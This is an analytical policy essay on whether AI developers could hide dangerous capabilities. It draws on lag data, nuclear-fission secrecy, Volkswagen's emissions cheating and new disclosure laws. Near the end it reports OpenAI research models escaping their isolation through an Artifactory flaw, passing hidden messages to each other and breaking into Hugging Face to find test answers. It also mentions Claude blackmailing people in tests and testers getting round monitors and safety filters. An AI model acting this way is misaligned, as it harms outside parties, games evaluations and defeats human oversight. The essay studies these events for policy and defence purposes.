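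Rivals get some hints from the leading companies themselves. OpenAI has published measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later training and the move to reasoning models. A rival could use the same figures to decide where to spend its money.

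Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many people believe Chinese developers have relied on it heavily, although several of those developers deny this. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly helped Moonshot but accounts for only part of its success. American companies have since made copying harder, for example by hiding their models' chains of thought. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that these defences, along with tighter limits on access to advanced chips, could increase Chinese developers' lag to about nine months.

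Finally, knowing that a capability is possible helps rivals match it. Before o1, a company considering investing in reasoning models had to allow for the chance that they would not work. Afterwards, it knew that they did and could justify spending much more on developing them.

Secrecy would remove some of these advantages. Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use or take encouragement from a success they have not heard about. The four months between o1 and R1 probably underestimate how long rivals would take to match a secret capability, because DeepSeek knew what OpenAI had achieved. The Mythos Preview case is a better guide, since OpenAI was already well advanced when the news came out. It suggests that when a capability comes from general progress, rivals can match it using shared methods alone.

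### Lags that nobody can measure

Almost all of these lags are measured from when a developer announces or releases a model, although the developer may have had the capability long before. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. He counts only proprietary models that the public can use, which excludes Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of that class for general use, in June 2026, more than three months after staff had started using Mythos Preview.

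The best private models may be even further ahead. OpenAI's figures on text prediction show another gap between GPT-6.2, its latest public model, and the next internal one. None of the comparisons include the internal models that Axios described in November. Counting the time a model is used internally before its release would lengthen the lag of open-weight models. It could lengthen or shorten the gap between two frontier developers, because the rival may also have a private model.

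These studies leave out capabilities that nobody announced. If a developer found one through an unusual training method and no rival repeated it, the published lags would not reflect that, so they may make matching look faster and more certain than it is. But the studies would also leave out any cases where rivals matched an unannounced capability and stayed silent too.

The published lags are useful mainly for capabilities that come from general progress, such as better programming. They are weak evidence of how long Developer A's lead would last if it depended on an unusual training method.

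## Whether a discoverer gains by announcing or by staying silent

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within about two months, but outsiders could learn from this only because OpenAI sold its model and let a government institute test it. The no-suppression argument therefore needs its third premise, that at least one finder gains by announcing. This is easier to believe about a cancer cure than about a capability its owner can use in private.

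### What a cure and an AI capability earn

A drug company earns nothing from a cure until it sells the drug, and it cannot do that in secret. Hiding the cure could benefit the company only by protecting sales of its older drugs.

An AI developer can benefit from a capability without selling it. Its staff can use a new model, which rivals cannot buy, to write code, run experiments and design the next model. If this speeds up their research, the developer reaches later capabilities sooner.

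*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about what companies would do with models that could carry out AI research. The table shows how many interviews included each reason for keeping such a model internal or releasing it.

| Reason to keep a model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
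|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would benefit from it | 12 | The company needs revenue and investment | 10 |
| Computing power is limited | 10 | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Others might copy or misuse it | 6 | The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| | | Outsiders would find valuable uses for it | 4 |
| | | The knowledge would spread anyway | 3 |

The point about computing power has no parallel in medicine. A developer has a limited number of chips, and those serving customers cannot also run its experiments. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, selling access to the model would be better than using it internally only if customers paid more than ten times what the computing cost the developer.

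The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the counts are more useful for identifying plausible motives than for forecasting. A developer can also disclose some of its work and keep the rest secret. One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it in-house, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

Developer A probably couldn't earn much from breaking into networks, which is usually a crime. But a model that can hack is likely to be very good at programming too, and could speed up the company's research. Announcing the hacking skill would draw attention to the whole model, so Developer A has a reason to stay silent even if it never intends to attack anyone.

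### What a developer gains by announcing

The most obvious gain from announcing is money. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that secrecy is less likely than people think, because AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. A drug company with steady sales could keep a discovery secret more easily than an AI developer that depends on its next round of investment.

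Announcements also attract staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. In his view, published safety methods and detailed risk analyses can spread this way. He has an obvious interest in presenting his company like this, but he describes a real reward for openness that a purely financial comparison would miss.

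A warning can also bring prestige. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about it. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether "most dangerous" has become a way of saying "most powerful", and whether talk of danger might hide a shortage of computing power. Even if the announcement was partly advertising, the banks still got the warning. A developer that likes to advertise its models' power is also less likely to hide it.

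A developer can choose which of a model's abilities to advertise. According to Mills, an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. OpenAI could gain prestige from those solutions without disclosing how well the model could hack. Disclosing dangerous behavior can also bring bad publicity, as when Anthropic attracted hostile headlines for publishing tests in which Claude blackmailed people.

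A developer usually gains more by announcing first than by announcing second. Suppose private use is worth g a month, an announcement would end that benefit, and the developer would lose L if a rival announced first. If rivals announce at an average rate of λ per month, waiting a little longer is worthwhile when:

g > λL

For example, suppose private use is worth $100 million a month and being first to announce is worth $300 million. The developer should stay silent if it expects a rival to take more than three months to announce, and otherwise announce at once. The figures are invented, but the example shows why close competition favours announcing and a clear lead favours silence.

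The same rule can keep several developers silent without any agreement between them. When one decides to wait, λ falls for the others, so waiting becomes more attractive to them too. A rumour that somebody is about to announce has the opposite effect and could lead several of them to announce within days.

### Ten holders

Even if most developers prefer silence, a single developer can still announce the capability. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because it takes only one person who overestimates its benefits.

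Suppose ten developers each have a capability, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of announcing it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Bostrom and colleagues call this a curse because the step may do harm, as publishing instructions for a weapon would. The same arithmetic can reassure supporters of the no-suppression argument, because the chance that at least one of ten reluctant developers will reveal the capability is more than even.

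The calculation assumes that the ten developers decide independently, but developers often have the same reasons for silence. They may all fear helping rivals, provoking regulators or arming criminals. Suppose there is a 90% chance that conditions favour silence, in which case each developer announces with probability 0.01, and a 10% chance that conditions favour announcing, in which case each announces with probability 0.91. Each developer's overall probability of announcing is still 0.1, but the chance that at least one announces falls from 65% to about 19%. It would take more than 90 developers to bring it back to 65%.

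Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. If developers followed it, a developer who wanted to warn the public might stay silent because they believed the others disagreed. The principle would prevent some reckless announcements, but it would also make needed warnings less likely.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Physicists faced this choice after the discovery that a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an enormous explosion.

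Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that in 1935 Szilard proposed an agreement to share dangerous results only among physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they abhorred scientific secrecy. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised secrecy again in New York in early 1939.

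On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he told Joliot that physicists should not publish if uranium turned out to release neutrons. The original letter, among the papers of Joliot and Szilard, is much more tentative. In it, Szilard called the letter a precaution, said the Americans had reached no definite conclusions, and promised a cable if they did. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's group assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. The group published its discovery that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

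Fermi and Szilard's group had found the same thing and sent their own papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, much as someone applying the principle of conformity would. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

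Szilard's friends quickly built support for a pact. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of *Physical Review* agreed to help.

Joliot refused. On 5 April he cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already told the press about the Washington group's experiments. Szilard replied that those experiments concerned a rarer and harmless kind of neutron. Joliot answered that he had considered the question and now favoured publishing. In a letter later that month, he accepted an agreement in principle but insisted that it include every laboratory able to work on the problem.

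Joliot's colleagues later remembered other reasons, according to Weart. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. He feared that rivals would take the credit, and without it the French might struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power. He also expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. According to OSTI, the self-censorship effort largely collapsed when he declined to cooperate.

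The spring of 1939 supports the announcement premise. Several groups were willing to stay silent, but one had enough to gain from publishing that it went ahead. Within about a year, however, the same community had become secretive. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's collaborators, had followed Fermi's work through journals before the war. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* reports that scientists stopped sharing such results once war broke out in September. Weart dates fairly complete censorship to 1940.

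One of the unpublished discoveries Weart lists is especially relevant to AI. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union worked out that a nuclear reactor was possible if they could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. None of them published it. The German and American groups had not agreed to protect each other's secrets, but each had its own military or commercial reasons for silence.

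The Americans withheld more in 1940. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, asked Szilard whether he should publish a short paper that pointed towards plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner thought his idea too speculative to do harm, but the paper was withheld. The editor of *Physical Review* did not forward the journal's withheld papers for publication until March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima. In a letter quoted by APS News (2024), he described them as "voluntarily withheld" and warned that printing them might still bring criticism.

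The silence was itself evidence of secret work. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and *Physical Review* had printed the result in 1940. Early in 1942 he looked for American responses and found none. He also noticed that prominent American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

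Flerov was right, but missing papers are ambiguous evidence. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, points out that the Soviet Union had a pact with Nazi Germany when Flerov's discovery appeared, which was another good reason for Americans to ignore it. Moscow also had spies, so it did not depend on Flerov's reasoning. The gap in the journals was useful to an expert who knew which papers to expect, but not to the general public.

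### The prediction that developers will hide their best models

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that AI developers would be more likely to keep a breakthrough secret, as fission physicists did in 1940, than to publish it, as they did in 1939. His essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that the public typically learned of a frontier capability 3 to 9 months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to extend this delay while they used the system to build more powerful ones.

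Kokotajlo argues that company leaders would stay silent because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and an order to stop. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the project from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. Company leaders might tell the White House, since a president who already knew would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Secrecy would also be easier because AI would do much of the research, so fewer people would be in a position to leak.

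He admits that secrecy might fail if developers had to train AGI through millions of conversations with customers, which would be hard to hide. Otherwise he thinks secrecy is feasible, and he fears that a few dozen people would decide whether the system was safe.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2 December 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen because releasing a model takes effort away from building the next one. A company that releases a model has to build safeguards and user interfaces, prepare secure versions for its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides.

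Releases may also become less popular. If each new model threatens another group of workers, a developer might expect the government to react more strongly to a release than to secret research. Patel thinks the revenue from selling today's models will seem small compared with the reward for reaching superintelligence first.

He adds that the gap in ability can grow even if the delay stays the same. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

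### Estimates of the gap

There is less agreement about the size of the gap today. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimates in *How useful is the information you get* that access to an AI company's private information is about as valuable as seeing semi-public information from 2.5 months in the future. He thinks competition has made companies release models faster than they used to. Some recorded delays are much longer than others, partly because they start and end at different points.

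| Case or estimate | What it covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining to release | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | First known existence of the project to release | 10 months |
| Kokotajlo's guess, 2025 | Capability first exists to public announcement | 3–9 months |
| Shlegeris's guess | Value of all inside information | 2.5 months |
| Mythos Preview | Staff start using it to official announcement | 42 days |

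The two longest delays date from before 2025, when OpenAI had less competition. The company spent months testing GPT-4 after pretraining and was still developing o1 during part of the ten-month delay, so neither delay is evidence that it withheld a finished product. Still, it knew much earlier than outsiders what kind of model was coming.

The 42 days for Mythos Preview are the best evidence for a gap of only weeks, but this is a single case, and Anthropic announced the model without releasing it to the public. The announcement matters more to network defenders than a release, because it was enough to alert them that they needed to prepare.

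Mills's sources described internal models in November that were far more powerful than the public ones. This fits Patel's prediction better than the idea that the gap is shrinking, though it is also consistent with a gap of weeks, since models can improve a great deal in that time. Shlegeris himself expects the trend to reverse if one company pulls clearly ahead, because it will feel less pressure to release anything.

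### Waiting periods

If private research is the main reward for silence, a government could limit that reward. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes an initial length of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

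Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, welcomes the idea but wants a longer period. His group estimates from modelling that a period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, and for the longer period he generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to improve its models in steps too small to count.

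The waiting period would make silence less rewarding without forbidding it. The g in the earlier rule would fall sharply for up to 90 days, and a developer that could not use its model for research might as well sell it. But the developer could also keep the model secret until the waiting period ended and then start using it.

Patel's amendment closes this gap by letting a developer use a model to build its successor only after that model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. Each month of secrecy would then delay the private reward by a month. The public version could have safeguards and even refuse to help with advanced AI research, so the developer would not have to give its rivals a research tool.

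An obvious objection to release is that some models may be too dangerous. Patel replies that such a model is even more dangerous inside the company, where it could corrupt the training of its successor. He argues that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting a model to work on its successor. This is convincing if the danger is that the model will disobey, but less so if the danger is that it will obey the wrong person. A loyal model released to the public could still help a terrorist who got past its safeguards, whereas a company can choose which of its staff may use a model internally.

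Either rule would also need to cover all the leading developers, and somebody would have to check that they obeyed. A company willing to hide a model might also hide how it uses the model.

### When silence protects people

Szilard wanted secrecy because he feared a German bomb, and he may have been right to want it. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a colleague found that graphite was a suitable moderator for a reactor, and they kept the result secret. German physicists tested graphite in 1941 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce. If the Americans had published their measurements, the Germans might have noticed the mistake.

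The benefit of withholding a capability depends on whether the people denied it can find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this question for open-weight AI, treating each group of users separately. When DeepSeek released R1, several of these groups could more easily get a capable reasoning model, so an American company gained less by withholding its own. But some groups find a released model harder to use than others do. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. A government could arrange that, but most criminals with an ordinary computer could not, so an American company's decision to withhold a similar model would still affect them.

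The case for withholding a model is also stronger than the case for hiding that it exists. A criminal who only knows that the model exists cannot use it to break into a hospital. Announcing a capability may encourage other developers to pursue it, as the announcement of o1 probably did, but it also gives hospitals time to prepare.

Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government to learn of the milestones through spying. "Stalin was more informed about the Manhattan project than Congress," he writes. In AI Futures Project's essay, he recommends a compromise in which companies would publish their internal models' test scores and their reasons for thinking the models are safe, and would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access,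 but would not release the weights.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied whether openness makes a race more dangerous. In their model, developers can improve their chance of winning by neglecting safety, which makes an accident more likely. They compare races in which everyone knows each other's capabilities with races in which each developer knows only its own. Whether openness makes the race more dangerous depends on how reliably the more capable developer wins.

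A common way to express this gives a developer with capability a, facing a rival with capability b, the following chance of winning:

a^d / (a^d + b^d)

The parameter d measures how decisive an advantage in capability is. A developer twice as capable as its rival wins 50% of the time when d is 0, 67% when d is 1, and 97% when d is 5.

When decisiveness is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners is not worth the risk, and the race is safe whatever the developers know. As decisiveness rises, private information is at first more dangerous than public information, because developers may wrongly believe they are behind and take risks to catch up. Public information becomes more dangerous only when decisiveness is high, because developers who know they are almost level then have a strong reason to sacrifice safety for a small advantage.

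This is a problem for Kokotajlo. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one, and the race might be decisive enough to make openness dangerous. He has to answer that rivals are already working as hard as they can, so news cannot make them work harder. The response to o1 suggests that news still changes how developers spend their money, although the race was slower then. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

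### What developers publish

Developers sometimes volunteer alarming results. OpenAI disclosed that one of its research models had broken through network isolation and, according to unwire.hk, described new rules at the same time that keep its frontier-model training environments off the internet. Such disclosures show that silence is not always the best choice for a company, but we can't tell from them how many similar results companies have kept to themselves.

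AI research publishing appears to be becoming less open. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several staff members before they could publish. Former employees told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

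The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found a similar decline in what companies disclose about their models. Their average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes to some of the index's questions and to the companies it covered.

Companies also keep some of their safety research in-house, though it would seem to be the easiest kind to share. Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work was unpublished. Shlegeris thinks the most important thing insiders know and outsiders don't is how companies make their models behave well. Little is public, for example, about how the leading companies train a model's character.

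Much of this silence may be innocent, because writing a paper takes weeks and many results are too minor to justify the time. Researchers at Anthropic have said that they are generally free to publish but have to weigh a paper's usefulness against the time it would take. A lack of time alone can therefore keep a company from warning people.

Whether a discovery becomes public can depend on a single company. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between making a model larger and training it on more data. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them but had kept quiet, so the public learned them from DeepMind. Under the rules reported in 2025, DeepMind might have held that paper back for six months.

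## What journals, evaluators and regulators can see

The fourth premise of the no-suppression argument is that outside checks or physical traces would reveal a hidden capability. The outside checks come from journals, evaluators and regulators, which all depend heavily on what developers give them. If DeepMind had held back its Chinchilla paper, for example, no journal could have demanded it.

| Who checks | What reaches them | Who decides that | What they can compel |
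|---|---|---|---|
| Journals and conferences | Papers that researchers submit | The researchers and their employer | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators | Models and records that a developer shares | The developer, by agreement | Only what the agreement promises |
| California and New York | Risk summaries and incident reports | The law, though the developer writes them | Reports, under threat of a fine |
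| The EU's AI Office | Reports on models and serious incidents | The law and a code of practice | Documents or access to a model, under threat of a fine |

### Papers that nobody submits

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless its organisers entered it in a public register before enrolling patients. If a company then withholds a disappointing result, the register still shows that the trial took place, and other researchers can ask what happened to it.

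Unlike medicine, which registers clinical trials, AI has no register for tests of dangerous capabilities. If Developer A tests whether its model can break into networks and doesn't disclose it, outsiders have no record of the test to ask about. Journals' threat to reject unregistered studies would also be weaker in AI, because Developer A can use its model without persuading anyone, whereas a drug company needs trial results to persuade regulators and doctors.

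Peer review does little to uncover what a paper leaves out. Reviewers read the text and sometimes the code, but they usually can't run an unreleased model. A developer could publish an accurate paper about its model's mathematical skill, and the reviewers would have no reason to ask whether the model can also hack.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators get much closer access to the models, but they can test only the version they receive. The version can matter a lot, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded at an attack where the earlier one had failed. Evaluators also have little time. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, according to Maheshwari and colleagues.

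Better access helps outside testers find weaknesses. Anthropic invited David Rein of METR to attack some of the systems it uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he spent three weeks on this and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also invited British and American government testers to try non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies then fixed those flaws.

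Two recent arrangements go further. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to act as "embedded assessors". Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

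The scope of access matters most for a secret like Developer A's. Someone with an employee's access might hear a colleague mention the model or see its name in a shared document. An assessor with an agreement to study one product could do that job very well without learning that the model exists. Even METR's staff at Anthropic might miss a project that the company hid from most of its employees.

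If an assessor did find the model, the company could redact much of the assessor's report, because it can call almost anything about an unreleased model confidential. Readers might learn that the assessor was worried but not why. Delaying the report could do more harm than redacting it, since even a vague warning can prompt a hospital to check its defences, but no amount of detail helps after the attack.

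Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two have a similar kind of access, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR works at Anthropic by voluntary agreement, which a company with something to hide could refuse.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A legal right to test a product does not guarantee that the test will reveal anything. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. During a test, the cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. On the road, the software weakened the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

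Regulators relied on laboratory tests and missed Volkswagen's emissions cheating for years. Rival carmakers could have bought a Volkswagen and measured its emissions on a public road, and they had a commercial reason to do so, but none exposed the company. American authorities later took action against Daimler and Fiat Chrysler over undisclosed emissions software in their own diesels, so some rivals may have kept quiet to avoid scrutiny of their own cars.

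The discovery came from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that expected American diesels to be clean. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. A BMW stayed mostly within the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Passat 5 to 20 times.

The engineers published their results in May 2014, about six years after the first cars went on sale. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It did not confess until September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesels for the next model year.

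One small team was enough to find the evidence that exposed Volkswagen's secret, but by then the secret had lasted six years, well past the six-month mark. Even good evidence did not settle the matter until regulators threatened the company's sales. The engineers could also obtain the product without asking its maker, an advantage nobody has over Developer A. If Developer A keeps its model in-house, outsiders can observe it in action only if it attacks them.

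### Laws that cover internal use

Lawmakers have started to require reports on models that developers use only internally. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Maheshwari and colleagues describe the text of the two laws as substantially identical. Both require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company.

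The EU's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, and those that don't sign it must show compliance another way.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Computing used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
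| Revenue needed for the fullest duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Reports on internal risk | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Part of a report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
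| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The thresholds are based on computing power because it is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A company that found a way to train a model as good at hacking as Developer A's with less computing power could stay below California's threshold and have no obligations to the state.

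Suppose instead that Developer A is above both of California's thresholds and filed a risk summary the day before it discovered what its model could do. It could then wait about three months to file the next one, or longer if it could defend a different schedule as reasonable. Three months is half of the six-month period in which most of the harm from secrecy might occur.

The shorter deadlines for reporting incidents would not help, because a dangerous capability alone does not count as an incident under SB 53. The law's definition mostly covers events that have caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

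Even a prompt report would go only to officials. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined incident data. An official who read about Developer A's model could ask questions, but a hospital could not obtain the report and might never know it existed.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to file a required report, makes a false statement or breaks its own safety plan. That is not much of a deterrent for a company that spends billions on computing. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The EU's AI Office can also demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself. SB 53 gives California no comparable right.

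European law is less clear about whether it covers purely internal models. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the market. One of the Act's introductory passages exempts a developer's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A developer might argue that research fits this exception. However, the code of practice's definition of "use" includes a developer's own use of a model, and the code requires signatories to describe how the model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

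Congress has not passed a comparable law. In early December 2026 it had three major proposals before it, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would give officials the kind of leverage that made Volkswagen confess, but not over a company that never planned to release its model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be more likely to hear about internal models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

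### What developers should report

Two papers from 2026 found that existing rules let developers decide most of what their disclosures and safety plans contain. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what information about internal models a developer should disclose. Maheshwari and colleagues note that the American laws require a company to write a safety plan and follow it but set no minimum standard for the plan.

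Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to file a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Developer A would have to report its model without waiting for the next quarterly summary. The report would cover two threats, a model that misbehaves by itself and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer would describe the means, motive and opportunity.

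The developer would report tests of the model's abilities as evidence of its means. Evidence of motive would include any bad behaviour in real use and the results of "honeypot" tests, which tempt the model to misbehave when it seems that nobody is watching. Opportunity covers what the model has permission to do and how closely people monitor it. The part about employees would cover how many people have access to the internal model and how much more harm they could do with it than with a public one. This part would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because it might help a malicious employee.

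Charnock and colleagues propose four categories: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. One of their examples under capabilities is a sudden jump in hacking ability between a company's public and internal models, which is what Developer A is hiding. Under usage, they ask whether models work for seconds or days without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

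They also want test scores after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The two tests they suggest, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, measure skill at AI research and programming. Developer A could report both scores without revealing how good its model was at hacking, so the separate question about sudden jumps matters more.

Developers worry that such reports would help their competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing brief summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. This would protect training methods well, but network owners might find a brief summary too vague to know what to prepare for. Charnock and colleagues concede that no arrangement can fully remove the risk to a company's reputation, since regulators may dislike what they read. That risk also gives companies a reason to leave things out, and in both papers the developer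 writes its own report. After Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, it would be unwise to accept such a report without some way to check it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a detailed timeline, so readers can compare what OpenAI knew with what outsiders knew.

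OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The dates of events inside OpenAI come from the company's published technical report on the incident.

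| Date in 2026 | What insiders knew | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff trace suspicious activity to ExploitGym but let the test continue | Nothing |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that someone or something has taken control of Artifactory, and reports a flaw to its maker | Nothing |
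| 11–13 July | Nobody has yet connected OpenAI's models to the break-in at Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face does not know which model was responsible | An AI agent has broken into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | No more than on 16 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI is still investigating | OpenAI's models did it, including one that was unreleased |
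| 28 July | OpenAI has found a few other accounts that its models used | The unreleased model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
| 5 August | OpenAI is preparing its technical report | The agents had been leaving each other messages for months |

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), five days before OpenAI published its own. Hugging Face had detected the break-in with its own AI tools and recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. When its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse these actions, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. An investigator without the equipment to run such a model would have worked much more slowly.

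OpenAI (2026) admitted its role in the attack a day after finding the link, but it had little chance of keeping it secret. Hugging Face had already told the public and the police about the attack, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

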